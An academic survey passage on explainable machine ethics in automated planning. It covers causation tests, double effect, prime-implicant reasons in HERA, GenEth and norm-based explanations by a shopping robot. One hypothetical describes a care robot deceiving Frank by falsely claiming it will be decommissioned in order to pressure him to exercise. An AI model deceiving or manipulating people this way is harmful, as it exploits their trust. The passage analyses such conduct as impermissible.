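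*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that cares for Frank and wants him to exercise. It can beg him, or it can exploit his affection by telling him falsely that it will be decommissioned if he does not stay healthy. The modellers mark lying as bad and begging as neutral, so deontology forbids the lie, and the system explains that the plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad. This explanation is faithful, but it only repeats an entry in the model. The lie would pass a utilitarian check, since both plans leave Frank healthy, unless the modellers also marked Frank's being deceived as bad.

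### Two tests of causing

The do-no-harm verdict also depends on what counts as causing harm. Krarup and colleagues check whether any action in the plan had the bad fact as an effect. Lindner and Möllney use the "but-for" test, which checks whether the fact would have been false if the agent had not acted.

The tests disagree when an action produces a fact that already held. Suppose one patient was awake before the robot arrived, and in the model, crossing the ward leaves everyone in it awake. By the effect test, the robot caused this patient to be awake, because he is awake at the end and that was an effect of one of the robot's actions. By the but-for test it did not, because he would have been awake anyway, and if he complained, an apology for waking him would be false.

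To apply the but-for test to a whole plan, Lindner and colleagues replace actions with empty ones, run the plan again and check whether the harm still occurs. If a later action is no longer possible, the program skips it. The program has to try every subset of the actions, because several actions may each be enough to cause the harm. For example, a robot that crosses the ward on its way out and again on its way back may wake the patients each time, so removing only one crossing would still leave them awake. The plan is permissible only if the harm still occurs whichever subset is removed.

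The effect test can also miss harm. In the trolley model that Lindner and colleagues use, pulling the lever only changes the lever's position. The trolley then moves as a separate event, outside the bystander's control, and kills whoever is on its track. Because death is not an effect of any of the bystander's actions, pulling the lever would cause no harm according to the effect test. It does cause harm according to the but-for test, since the man on the side track survives if the bystander does not pull. Krarup and colleagues get the expected verdict from the simpler effect test because they wrote the death directly into the effects of pulling.

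Even the but-for test is open to moral disagreement. Suppose the robot shuts a noisy door, which lets the wakeful patient fall asleep, and then bumps into his bed and wakes him. He is no worse off than when the robot arrived. Lindner and colleagues would still call the plan impermissible, because without the bump he would be asleep. They contrast this with a do-no-harm principle that Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed in 1994, which accepts harm at the end if it was present at the start.

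### Double effect

The principle of double effect permits some harm as a side effect but never as a means to the agent's goal. It requires information about the agent's intentions, which the other principles ignore. Lindner and colleagues treat the goal of the planning model as the agent's intention, and call a plan permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
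2. At least one fact in the goal is good.
3. No fact in the goal is bad.
4. No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The final state has a value above zero.

The program tests whether a bad fact is a means by deleting it from the effects of some or all of the actions that produce it and running the plan again. If the goal then fails, the bad fact was a means. In the footbridge case, the effect of pushing is that the man lies dead on the track. Without that effect, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death was a means to saving them. In the lever case, the five still survive when the program deletes the one man's death, so his death is a side effect.

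The principle therefore permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man, although both actions lead to a state worth 4. It forbids pushing for two reasons, because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is a means to the goal. The second reason would still apply if the modellers had marked pushing as neutral, so this verdict depends less on a single number than the deontological one does.

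Whether the man's death counts as a means still depends on how the model divides the situation into facts. The model combines his position and his death in one fact, "dead on the track". If it had used two facts, one for his being on the track and one for his being dead, deleting his death would leave his body in the trolley's path. The five would still survive, so his death would no longer count as a means.

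The choice of goal also affects whether a plan is permissible. In the model that Krarup and colleagues use, the only goal is `done`, which is neutral, so pulling the lever would fail the requirement that the goal be good. Lindner and colleagues make the survival of the five the goal, but by their own definition, doing nothing is then not a plan, because it does not reach the goal. The neutral goal lets us compare pulling the lever with refraining as two plans for the same task.

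### The cost of checking

Some principles take far longer to check than others. Lindner and colleagues measured this by computational complexity, which describes how the worst-case work grows with the size of the problem. Deontology is quick to check because a program only has to look up the value of each action in the plan.

Checking do-no-harm with the but-for test is co-NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that a given counterexample makes a plan impermissible, but nobody knows a fast general method for proving that no counterexample exists. Trying every subset of the actions in a 30-action plan would mean checking more than a billion subsets. Double effect is equally hard to check, because its test for means also involves trying many combinations. The effect test is much faster, since it needs only one pass through the plan, but it makes the mistakes described above.

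Checking whether a finished plan is permissible under utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as the general problem of finding out whether a plan exists. To approve a plan, the program must establish that no sequence of actions leads to a better state. Checking is equally hard under a principle that Lindner and colleagues base on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. This principle forbids the robot to leave any harm that some other plan would have avoided, and under it neither trolley case has a permissible plan.

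These results matter for explanation because it can be easier to show that a plan caused harm than to show that it didn't. If the robot finds that skipping one action would have left the patients asleep, it can show the nurse that action. To show her that its plan caused no harm, it may have to check that skipping any combination of actions would not have left them asleep.

### Reasons available in other designs

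Designers have also built ethics into robots without this kind of principle. Each design leaves a different record of the decision, so the reasons the robot can report also differ. The examples below assume that the hospital robot took the corridor.

| Design | A reason the robot could give |
|---|---|
| Moral values with do-no-harm | Crossing the ward would have woken four patients. |
| Ranked concerns | Waking patients is a worse violation than arriving late. |
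| Simulated consequences | In simulation, the ward route woke four patients and the corridor route woke none. |
| Ethically constrained policy | A constraint rules out entering the ward at night. |
| Principle learned from cases | The corridor does better at avoiding harm, which ethicists put first in a similar case. |

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses ranked concerns. As Lindner and colleagues describe the method, it grades violations by severity and orders plans by their worst violations. If two plans differ in their worst violation, the robot can cite that difference to explain why it chose one over the other. The ranking does not record whether a harm was a means or a side effect, so the robot could not use that distinction to defend its choice.

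In an earlier study of an unmanned aircraft, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that their program behaves unethically only when none of its other options is more ethical. This strongly supports the explanation "all my other plans were worse". But the proof covers only the plans the aircraft had. If its designers gave it poor ones, the explanation would be true but a weak justification.

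In the simulation approach of Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), the robot predicts the result of each possible action and takes the action with the best outcome. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "governor" that combines such a simulator with explicit rules for choosing between the predicted outcomes. Since the robot also simulates the actions it rejects, it already has much of the material for a contrastive explanation, but it may still be unable to give one. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Alan Winfield calls his own robot an "ethical zombie" because its designers had fixed its rules for minimising harm and it could not justify its decisions afterwards.

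Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) apply ethical principles to an agent that learns from rewards. Such an agent typically follows a policy, which assigns an action to every state, instead of a single plan. If a constraint rules out an action, the robot can cite the constraint. If several actions remain, it usually takes the one with the highest expected reward, so its reason depends on many possible futures and their probabilities. According to Krarup and colleagues, this work does not cover how to generate explanations, and neither does that of Vanderelst and Winfield or the 2016 work on ranked concerns.

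GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, learns a principle from cases that ethicists have judged. *GENETH* gives the example of a system that reminds patients to take their medication and must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses. For each case, an ethicist says which action is better and scores how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. It then searches for a principle that covers every judgment but none of the same judgments with the better and worse actions swapped.

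When two cases have the same scores but opposite judgments, GenEth asks the ethicist what distinguishes them. In one case, a patient refuses medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the system should not notify anyone. In another, the medicine offers the same small benefit but the patient does not respond at all, and the system should notify the overseer. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by adding a duty to maximise interaction. On the final scores for harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction, notifying gets (0, 1, −1, 1) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 1, −1), a difference of (0, 2, −2, 2). The learned principle says that notifying is better if any of these clauses holds:

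- It does better on harm by at least 1.
- It does better on interaction by at least 1.
- It does better on benefit by at least 3.
- It does worse by no more than 1 on harm, autonomy and interaction, and by no more than 3 on benefit.

The interaction clause decides the case of the unresponsive patient. The system can cite that clause and the case behind it, so it can answer one more "why?" than a system with only a table of values. But the case includes only the ethicist's decision, not the argument for it. The clauses can also be wrong outside the cases the program learned from. For example, the last clause holds even when the two actions have identical scores, so each would count as better than the other. Anderson and Anderson treat judgments about untested cases as provisional.

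A learned principle can also give the right verdict for an incomplete reason. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) applies the method to a car that may take control from its driver. From two cases, one where the driver steers round an object and one where the driver drifts between lanes, the program learns a clause that leaves the driver in control if doing so scores at most one point worse on staying in lane and on respecting the driver's autonomy. In the third case, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. The ethicist judges that the car should not take over, and scores preventing harm to people as a point in favour of that choice. The clause already gives this verdict, so the program learns nothing from the case. If the passenger asked why the car had not intervened, an explanation based on the clause would cite lanes and autonomy but not the hospital.

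## Finding the reason for a moral verdict and comparing it with the alternative

Someone who asks why a plan is permissible needs the reason for an ethical principle's verdict as well as the verdict. Lindner and Möllney developed a way to extract that reason from the principle itself. Krarup and colleagues later combined this method with hypothetical plans, so that a person can suggest an alternative and see how it differs morally from the robot's plan.

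### The principle as a formula

Lindner and Möllney built their method into HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library that evaluates actions under several ethical principles. HERA represents each principle as a logical formula about the situation, and an action is permissible if the formula is true. The program then searches the same formula for the reason behind the verdict, so designers don't have to write explanations in advance.

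These reasons explain the moral verdict on an action, but not necessarily why the robot chose it. If the hospital robot took the corridor only because the ward door was locked, HERA could still correctly report that the corridor route is permissible because it wakes nobody.

The main example is a symmetric trolley problem, with one person on each track. The trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it, in which case it will kill person 2. Suppose the bystander refrains, so person 1 dies and person 2 survives. Under do-no-harm, refraining is permissible if it causes nothing bad, and HERA uses the but-for test to decide what it causes. Four statements matter:

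- C₁: refraining causes person 1's death.
- B₁: person 1's death is bad.
- C₂: refraining causes person 2's survival.
- B₂: person 2's survival is bad.

The formula for refraining then comes down to

(¬C₁ ∨ ¬B₁) ∧ (¬C₂ ∨ ¬B₂),

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket requires that one outcome is either not caused by refraining or not bad. The full formula has two more brackets, for person 1's survival and person 2's death. Neither of these happened, so refraining cannot have caused them.

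B₁ is true and the other three statements are false. Both brackets are therefore true, and refraining is permissible.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

A prime implicant of a formula is a set of statements that guarantees the formula is true, but would not if any statement were removed. The formula for refraining has four prime implicants.

| Prime implicant | In words | True in this case? |
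|---|---|---|
| ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ | Refraining causes neither outcome. | yes |
| ¬C₁ ∧ ¬B₂ | Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad. | yes |
| ¬B₁ ∧ ¬C₂ | Person 1's death is not bad, and refraining does not cause person 2's survival. | no |
| ¬B₁ ∧ ¬B₂ | Neither outcome is bad. | no |

Lindner and Möllney print a different fact in the last two, apparently by mistake, but describe them correctly in their prose.

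A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that is true in the actual case, so refraining has two sufficient reasons. Both are correct, but both mention person 2's survival, which nobody would consider a harm. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) applies the same definition to programs that sort cases into classes, and notes that a single decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons.

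A prime implicate, by contrast, is a set of statements of which at least one must be true whenever the formula is true, and it contains no smaller set with this property. The prime implicates here are the two brackets, ¬C₁ ∨ ¬B₁ and ¬C₂ ∨ ¬B₂. HERA removes any statement in them that is false in the actual case. Person 1's death is bad, so HERA removes ¬B₁ and only ¬C₁ remains. This is a necessary reason, because refraining would have been impermissible if it had caused person 1's death. The second bracket is also a necessary reason, but to reverse the verdict through it, refraining would have to cause person 2's survival and that survival would have to be bad.

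### Necessary parts of sufficient reasons

To get a shorter answer, Lindner and Möllney borrow an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who proposed that what we call a cause is often an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a candle left under a curtain starts a fire. The candle was insufficient because it would not have started the fire without the curtain, but it was a necessary part of the combination because the curtain would not have caught fire without it. The candle and curtain together were sufficient, but they were unnecessary because a faulty heater could have started a fire too.

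HERA checks whether all the statements in a necessary reason appear together in one sufficient reason. It keeps ¬C₁, which appears in both sufficient reasons. It drops the other necessary reason because its statements, ¬C₂ and ¬B₂, never appear together. The robot can then say, "Refraining is permissible because refraining does not cause the death of person 1."

Mackie's definition requires the part to be insufficient by itself, but HERA relaxes this requirement. Under deontology, the only relevant fact is that refraining is not bad. Because that fact is enough to settle the verdict, the strict definition would exclude it and leave the robot with no reason to report.

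To explain why an action is impermissible, HERA negates the formula and repeats the procedure. The only sufficient reason why pulling the lever is impermissible is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each half of that is a necessary reason, so the robot can cite either. Citing both would be more natural, since "because person 2's death is bad" leaves out what the bystander did.

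The short explanation for refraining also depends on the modellers' decision to leave refraining out of every equation that determines a consequence. In the model, refraining can therefore never cause anything. Person 1's family might reply that a bystander who could have saved him and did nothing is partly responsible for his death, in which case the robot's reason would be the claim they dispute.

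### When several wrongs settle the verdict

Suppose pulling the lever would kill both people. Each death is enough to make pulling impermissible, so each gives a sufficient reason. A necessary reason has to cover both deaths, as in "pulling causes person 1's death or pulling causes person 2's death." It can't be part of a sufficient reason that concerns only one death, so there is no INUS reason, even under the relaxed definition.

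The same thing happens when the hospital robot crosses a ward and wakes four patients. Under do-no-harm, there are four sufficient reasons, one for each patient. Every necessary reason must include, for each patient, either that the robot woke him or that his being awake is bad, so there are 2⁴ = 16 necessary reasons. None of them is contained in a sufficient reason, so there is no INUS reason. In the footbridge case, double effect forbids the push on two separate grounds, so no INUS reason exists there either. The method therefore cannot give its most concise explanation when an action is wrong in more than one way.

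Lindner and Möllney conclude that a program that puts reasons into words must be ready to use the other types. The choice between them matters because a true reason can mislead. Waking the patient in bed 1 is enough to make the route impermissible, but a nurse who hears just that reason might conclude that she only has to move that patient.

Krarup and colleagues avoid this by defining a necessary reason as a minimal hitting set, a smallest set that contains at least one statement from every sufficient reason. In their example, a plan has three actions and the last two are bad. Each bad action is a sufficient reason for the verdict, so the hitting set contains both, and the system names both and suggests avoiding them. For the hospital robot, one hitting set contains the statements that the robot woke the patients in beds 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is what the nurse needs to know. Another contains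 the statements that the robot woke the patients in beds 1 and 2 and that it is bad for the patients in beds 3 and 4 to be awake. The program also needs a rule for choosing between hitting sets.

A different problem arises when several agents each do enough to cause the same harm. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes two factories that discharge wastewater into a lake, one making speakers and the other life-saving medicine. Either discharge alone would make the water too polluted for a village's treatment plant. Both factories start production at the same time, and the village loses its drinking water.

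By the but-for test, neither factory caused the loss, because the other's discharge would have caused it anyway. The do-no-harm principle would therefore permit both discharges, and each factory's control system could explain that its discharge did not cause the harm. Testing what would happen if the agent skipped each subset of its plan's actions doesn't help, because those subsets include only the agent's own actions.

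Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the NESS test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, so both factories are causes. If the speaker factory had started a few hours earlier and spoiled the water first, it alone would be the cause. The team turned the test into a logic program and proved that the program finds exactly the causes the definition specifies. If HERA used this test, it could no longer clear both factories, but someone would have to connect the two systems.

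### How long it takes to find a reason

HERA explains almost instantly why refraining is permissible under the do-no-harm principle, but an explanation under the principle of double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. A robot could take that long to prepare a report at the end of a shift, but not to answer a nurse's question. The program lists every combination of truth values that makes the formula true, discards those that make no sense, such as an action being both good and bad, and reduces the rest to prime implicants. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of statements.

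Lindner and Möllney note that HERA resembles a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, because it labels situations permissible or impermissible. Research on classifiers has since produced faster methods. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) starts from the "complete reason", a formula that captures every reason for a decision. For refraining, the complete reason is ¬C₁ ∧ (¬C₂ ∨ ¬B₂), which is the earlier formula without the false statement ¬B₁.

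Their algorithm finds the shortest necessary reasons from a formula of this kind without listing every combination. It takes time proportional to the size of the formula times the number of answers. Applied by hand to refraining, it gives ¬C₁, the same reason HERA finds through the INUS condition. When pulling the lever would kill two people, there is a shortest necessary reason but no INUS reason. Finding the shortest sufficient reasons remains hard in the worst case, although a second algorithm appeared quite efficient in tests. But these results concern classifiers such as decision trees, and they do not show how long it would take to find reasons under double effect.

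Darwiche and Ji also repeat an example that shows why a system should not be free to select which facts it mentions. An admissions program accepts Luna, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, and comes from a rich town. The decision has four sufficient reasons, and her home town is part of every one. If she had come from a poorer town, the program would have rejected her. An explanation that mentioned only her exam and grades would be true, but it would hide the bias.

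A necessary reason shows which facts would have to be different for the verdict to change, but not whether the robot could have changed them. For example, "if the patients' being awake were not bad" supposes different values but leaves the robot's route the same. Finding out what else the robot could have done requires planning again.

### From a question to a moral comparison

Krarup and colleagues add this second round of planning. In their example, a railway conductor faces the five-against-one case with a planning system that follows do-no-harm, and the system recommends leaving the lever alone. The conductor doesn't understand why it would let five people die. The conversation then has six steps:

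1. The conductor asks why the system refrained from pulling the lever, rather than pulling it, and chooses the principle to apply, here do-no-harm.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, that someone must pull the lever. It adds this constraint and the principle to the planning model.
3. The planner looks for a hypothetical plan that satisfies both. If there is none, the program removes the principle and plans again.
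4. The program finds a necessary reason for the verdict on each plan.
5. It compares the two reasons and puts the difference into sentences, together with the actions, verdicts and principle.
6. The conductor can ask another question or choose another principle.

Under the do-no-harm principle, the restricted model's goal rules out any harm caused by an action. Pulling the lever kills the one person, so no plan that includes pulling it can reach that goal.

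The program therefore removes the principle, and the planner returns a plan to pull the lever. The system can then tell the conductor that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm because it does not cause the deaths of the five, whereas pulling is impermissible because it causes the death of the one, which is much more informative than "no plan found". If the planner still found nothing without the principle, the system should say that the alternative appears impossible, not that it is wrong.

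But once the program removes the principle, nothing makes the planner limit the harm. Suppose the hospital robot took the corridor and a doctor asks why it didn't cross the ward. The shortest path through the ward wakes four patients, while a slightly longer path along the far wall wakes only one. Both break the do-no-harm principle, so the program removes that principle and the planner returns the shortest path. The robot then tells the doctor that her suggestion would have woken four patients, even though the path along the wall would have woken only one. A fairer program would search for the least harmful plan that satisfies her request.

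### The search for the best state

Step 2 can take much longer under utilitarianism, because the program tries combinations of facts from best to worst until the planner can reach one. The trolley model has three true-or-false variables, so there are only 2³ = 8 combinations. Everyone survives in the best two, which are each worth 6 and differ only in whether `done` is true, but the planner can't reach either. In the next combination, worth 4, the five are alive, the one is dead and `done` is true. The planner can reach it by pulling the lever, and it contains the goal, so the search ends at the third attempt.

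Each additional variable doubles the list, so 20 variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the planner took one second to rule out each, the whole list would take about 12 days. If the designers set a time limit and treat a timeout as proof that a state is unreachable, the program may skip a better state that the robot could have reached and report a worse plan as the best one.

The program also has to judge the alternative against all the plans in the original model. Suppose the system pulled the lever and the conductor asks why it did not refrain. If the program rules out pulling before it looks for the best reachable state, refraining passes the test because it leads to the best state left. That verdict would be wrong, because pulling leads to a better state in the original model.

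### Changing the principle between rounds

In the railway example, the conductor is not satisfied with the first answer and asks the same question again, this time choosing utilitarianism. The system answers that refraining from pulling the lever is permissible under do-no-harm because it does not cause the deaths of the five, and that pulling it is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees with the utilitarian verdict and has the lever pulled.

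Both statements are true, but the comparison is misleading because it applies a different principle to each plan. Pulling is still impermissible under do-no-harm, and refraining is impermissible under utilitarianism. The second answer leaves out both facts, so the plans look equally acceptable and the conductor can choose either. A conductor who wanted to pull the lever from the start could keep changing the principle until the system permitted it.

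In the earlier version of the system, Krarup and colleagues compare lying to Frank with begging him, and test both plans under the one principle the user has chosen. Doing the same in the railway example would remove the misleading comparison, and reporting all four verdicts would be even better. Users could still change the principle in the next round.

There is a good case for letting people try several moral principles, because the conductor is responsible for the lever and trying them may reveal a consideration the designers ignored. Krarup and colleagues intend users to continue until they understand the ethics of the plan or find a plan that meets their own moral standards. But the explanation "Five saved lives are better than one" leaves out that the system first ruled out pulling the lever, and that a person then chose a principle that allowed it. The family of the man on the side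 track should be able to learn this.

Designers can instead rank the principles in advance. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) does this and uses the highest-ranked principles that apply to the situation to determine which actions are permissible. If two principles share the top rank and conflict, there may be no permissible action. The system *Principles2Plan* (2025) uses a language model to turn broad principles into specific rules for a planning problem. The user reviews and ranks the rules before seeing a plan, which makes it harder to choose a ranking just to get a particular plan. Someone who dislikes the result could still change the ranking, so a record of changes would be useful here too.

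Another approach uses several moral theories at once. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) adapts a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which the agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome. According to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), an outcome counts against an action if it involves a violation of one of the theories that a different action would foreseeably have avoided. The agent chooses the action least likely to lead to such an outcome.

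In the five-against-one case, with do-no-harm and utilitarianism as the two theories, this would presumably produce a tie. In hindsight, someone could object to pulling because it killed a man, or to refraining because it left four more people dead than necessary. Each objection is certain to arise after the corresponding choice. The method would present both objections together without determining what the conductor should do. The 2023 paper acknowledges that combining incompatible theories can lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions.

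### Reasons that assume the principle

Lindner and Möllney point out that a listener who doesn't know the do-no-harm principle may not see why causing a death makes an action impermissible. Few people would need that explained, but if the hospital robot says the ward route is impermissible because it causes the patient in bed 3 to be awake, a visitor who has come to talk to that patient may wonder what is wrong with that.

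HERA's search for a short reason leaves out the principle and often the value as well. Naming the principle, as Krarup and colleagues do in their railway example, helps only a listener who knows what the name means. In their online study, even short explanations that didn't name the principle affected how people predicted the robot's verdict on a new dilemma, but they suspect that more complicated principles, such as double effect, may need their own explanation.

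Marfil and colleagues distinguish local questions, about a particular decision, from global ones, about how a robot makes decisions in general. The visitor's question is global, but an extracted reason answers only a local one. The robot could answer the visitor from information it already has: "I may not do anything that causes something bad. A patient being awake at night counts as bad, and crossing the ward would have woken four." This answer is longer, but it lets the visitor object to the rule, the value or the factual claim. *Principles2Plan* offers something similar before planning starts, since its language model explains why it derived each rule. But the system is meant for people with a basic understanding of automated planning and its formal languages, so it would not help the visitor.

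Neither approach explains why anyone should accept the principle. If the visitor asked why the robot may never cause harm, even to prevent a greater one, HERA could only repeat the formula.

### Stocker's hospital visit

A listener may understand the principle and still find it the wrong kind of reason. Michael Stocker (2008), in *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*, the French translation of *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), asks readers to imagine that they are in hospital, bored and recovering from a long illness. Smith has crossed town to visit again. When you thank him warmly, he protests that he is only doing his duty. He means this literally, though it sounds like modesty at first. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more.

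Stocker thinks Smith's visit lacks moral worth because Smith did not come for your sake. More broadly, he complains that people who act directly on the reasons modern ethical theories offer cannot have love or friendship, which require caring about a particular person. Lindner and Möllney raise this example as an objection to their own method. It would be absurd to tell a friend "I am visiting you because visiting is not bad", and "because it causes no harm" is no better. They think the explanation should mention care for the person.

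These sentences fall short partly because they explain why the visit was allowed, not why the visitor came. A robot with a planning model can also cite its goal, such as cheering up the patient. But Smith could cite the same goal, and if the robot chose this patient because she was the easiest to cheer up, she would have good reason to feel interchangeable.

Having the robot say "I came because I care about you" would not help unless something in its decision process corresponded to that claim. Stocker describes a psychiatrist who tells patients what he believes it is good for them to hear. A patient who asks when he can leave and is told "very soon" learns nothing about what the psychiatrist really thinks. A robot that claimed to care because patients like to hear it would be equally uninformative. If the patient's daughter had sent the robot, it could say, "Your daughter asked me to look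 in on you because she can't come until Friday." This explanation is faithful and refers to someone who does care.

A defender of principles could reply that principles only identify the right actions and leave the motive to something else. Stocker considers this kind of defence and asks why anyone should be interested in a theory that can't be put into practice. That question has less force against a planner, because the planner's principle guides its actions by ruling out plans.

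Stocker also accepts that people can do many morally important things, such as feeding the sick, well whatever their motives. The same is true of a robot that brings medicine to a nurses' station. The nurse wants to know whether it woke anyone and why, and the robot can answer her with a reason based on do-no-harm. The objection is more serious for a companion robot like Frank's. The robot can use deontology to condemn its lie, but not to explain that the lie betrays someone who has grown fond of the robot, because the formula does not refer to their relationship.

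## Justifying a choice between conflicting rules

An ethical principle applies one test to every plan, but people also judge robots by specific norms, such as the rule against stealing. A robot that follows many norms will sometimes have to choose which one to break and explain its choice. Kasenberg and colleagues built a shopping robot that does both. Its planner counts how often each possible plan breaks each norm, and the robot answers "why" questions by comparing the counts.

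### Norms as formulas about time

The robot plans in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, regardless of how the robot reached the first state. The planner looks for a policy rather than a single plan. The explanation method works only when every action has one possible result, in which case a policy always produces the same sequence of actions and so amounts to an ordinary plan.

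The team writes norms in a version of linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Gφ means that φ is true now and at every later step ("always"). Fφ means that φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually"). The robot, which can pay for the glasses or the watch but not both, has two norms:

⟨o⟩. G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩. F(leave ∧ holding(o))

The first norm is that the robot must never leave the store while holding an object o it has not bought. The second is that it must at some point leave while holding o. The symbol ⟨o⟩ means that the planner counts the objects for which the formula fails.

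The planner can't check such norms from the robot's current position alone, because they concern everything the robot has done so far. It attaches a record to each state, showing whether each norm is satisfied, broken or still open. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) limits the method to norms that a finite stretch of behaviour can satisfy or break, which excludes a norm such as "keep coming back to check on the patient, for ever".

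### Violation cost, weights and priorities

The violation cost of a plan under a norm is the number of objects for which the plan breaks that norm. In the shop, the costs are:

| What the robot does | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys the watch and steals the glasses | 1 | 0 |
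| Steals both | 2 | 0 |

Designers give each rule a priority and a weight. The planner compares plans by the highest-priority rules and considers lower-priority ones only to break ties. The rule against stealing has a higher priority (1) than the rule about bringing everything (0). Three of the plans involve no theft, and leaving with nothing is the worst of the three because it leaves two items behind. Buying the glasses and buying the watch are equally good, and the robot happens to buy the glasses.

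The planner can trade off norms that have the same priority. It multiplies the number of violations of each norm by that norm's weight and adds the results to get a total penalty. If both norms had the same priority and a weight of 1, buying the watch and stealing the glasses would have a penalty of 1, the same as buying only the glasses, so the robot might steal. A weight of 3 for stealing would prevent this theft, but not every theft. Suppose the robot could carry home four more of the items it has paid for if it stole a bag that the user did not ask for. Stealing the bag would add a penalty of 3 and leaving the items behind would add 4, so the robot would steal the bag. With a weight of 100, it would still steal the bag to carry 101 items. Kasenberg and colleagues note that designers may not know in advance how many objects there will be, which is one reason they added priorities.

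Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, rely on penalties alone in a program that schedules nurses. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 plus the number of missing nurses, while the penalty for ignoring a nurse's preference is 3. They set a higher penalty for understaffing because it is a greater threat to the hospital. But if the program minimises the total penalty, it will leave a shift one nurse short (a penalty of 6) rather than ignore three preferences (a penalty of 9). The program explains an assignment by working out what would have gone wrong without it. A ward manager who asked about the short shift might therefore learn that the program had left it short to satisfy three preferences, and could then raise the penalty for understaffing.

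Ranking rules by priority has the opposite weakness. If "do not steal" were near the top, the robot would let its owner die rather than steal the medicine he needed, unless the designers had ranked a norm about saving lives even higher.

### Answering a "why" question

A user can ask "why ψ?", where ψ is a formula about what the robot did. Krarup and colleagues offer seven forms of question, whereas this method accepts any formula of the kind the planner can handle. The program answers in up to three steps:

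1. It checks whether ψ is true. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It looks for any plan that would have made ψ false, ignoring the robot's norms. If there is none, the robot reports this. Asked "Why didn't you buy everything?", it replies, "It was impossible for me to buy everything."
3. If there is such a plan, the program adds "not ψ" as a temporary norm that outranks all the others, and plans again. The result is the hypothetical plan that does what the user has in mind while breaking the robot's own norms as little as possible. The program then compares its violations with those of the actual plan.

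If the user asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the hypothetical plan is to buy the watch and steal the glasses. This plan includes one violation of the rule against stealing, while the actual plan breaks only the lower-priority rule. The robot therefore answers that the alternative would have broken more important rules.

If the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, the hypothetical plan is to buy the watch instead, which also leaves one item behind. The robot replies that it could have avoided buying the glasses, "and that would not have broken more important rules". The wording is awkward but accurate, because nothing in the norms favoured the glasses.

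When an alternative is impossible, the program does not check why, so the user doesn't learn that the robot had too little money, the one thing the user could easily have changed.

Unlike the system in the railway example, the program keeps the robot's norms in force when it looks for an alternative, so in the hypothetical plan the robot steals one item instead of two. But the program doesn't look for the alternative closest to what happened. The robot talks about stealing the glasses, which it had in fact paid for. A plan to buy the glasses and steal the watch would have been no worse, and would have been easier to follow.

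For each broken norm, the program also stores the smallest set of facts that proves the violation. For the theft in the hypothetical plan, these facts are that at the final step the robot has left the store, is holding the glasses and has not bought them. The robot's spoken answers do not yet use this evidence, which would suit a listener who understands the norm perfectly but did not see what happened. The team has not adapted the evidence for other listeners.

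### From a formula to a sentence

The program turns the rule against stealing into English as follows:

1. It reads ⟨o⟩ as "for every object", which gives ∀o. G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)).
2. It moves "not" to the front. "For every object, always not" becomes "for no object, eventually", or ¬∃o. F(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)).
3. It combines the facts in brackets into a clause. The action becomes the main verb, what the robot is doing at the time follows "while", and what is true of the object follows "which". The result is "I eventually leave the store while holding o, which I have not bought".
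4. It replaces o with "anything", drops "eventually" and restores "not". To state a norm, it also adds "must".

The robot can then say, "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought." The 89 people in the team's study found such sentences easier to understand than raw translations like "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

The translation loses part of the other norm. The planner looks for a plan in which the robot leaves the store with as many objects as possible, and it counts each one left behind. In English, the norm becomes "I must leave the store while holding everything". A user who hears this could reasonably think that if the robot can't bring everything, bringing one item is no better than bringing none. Kasenberg and colleagues considered a wording closer to the formula but decided it would make the sentences needlessly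 complex.

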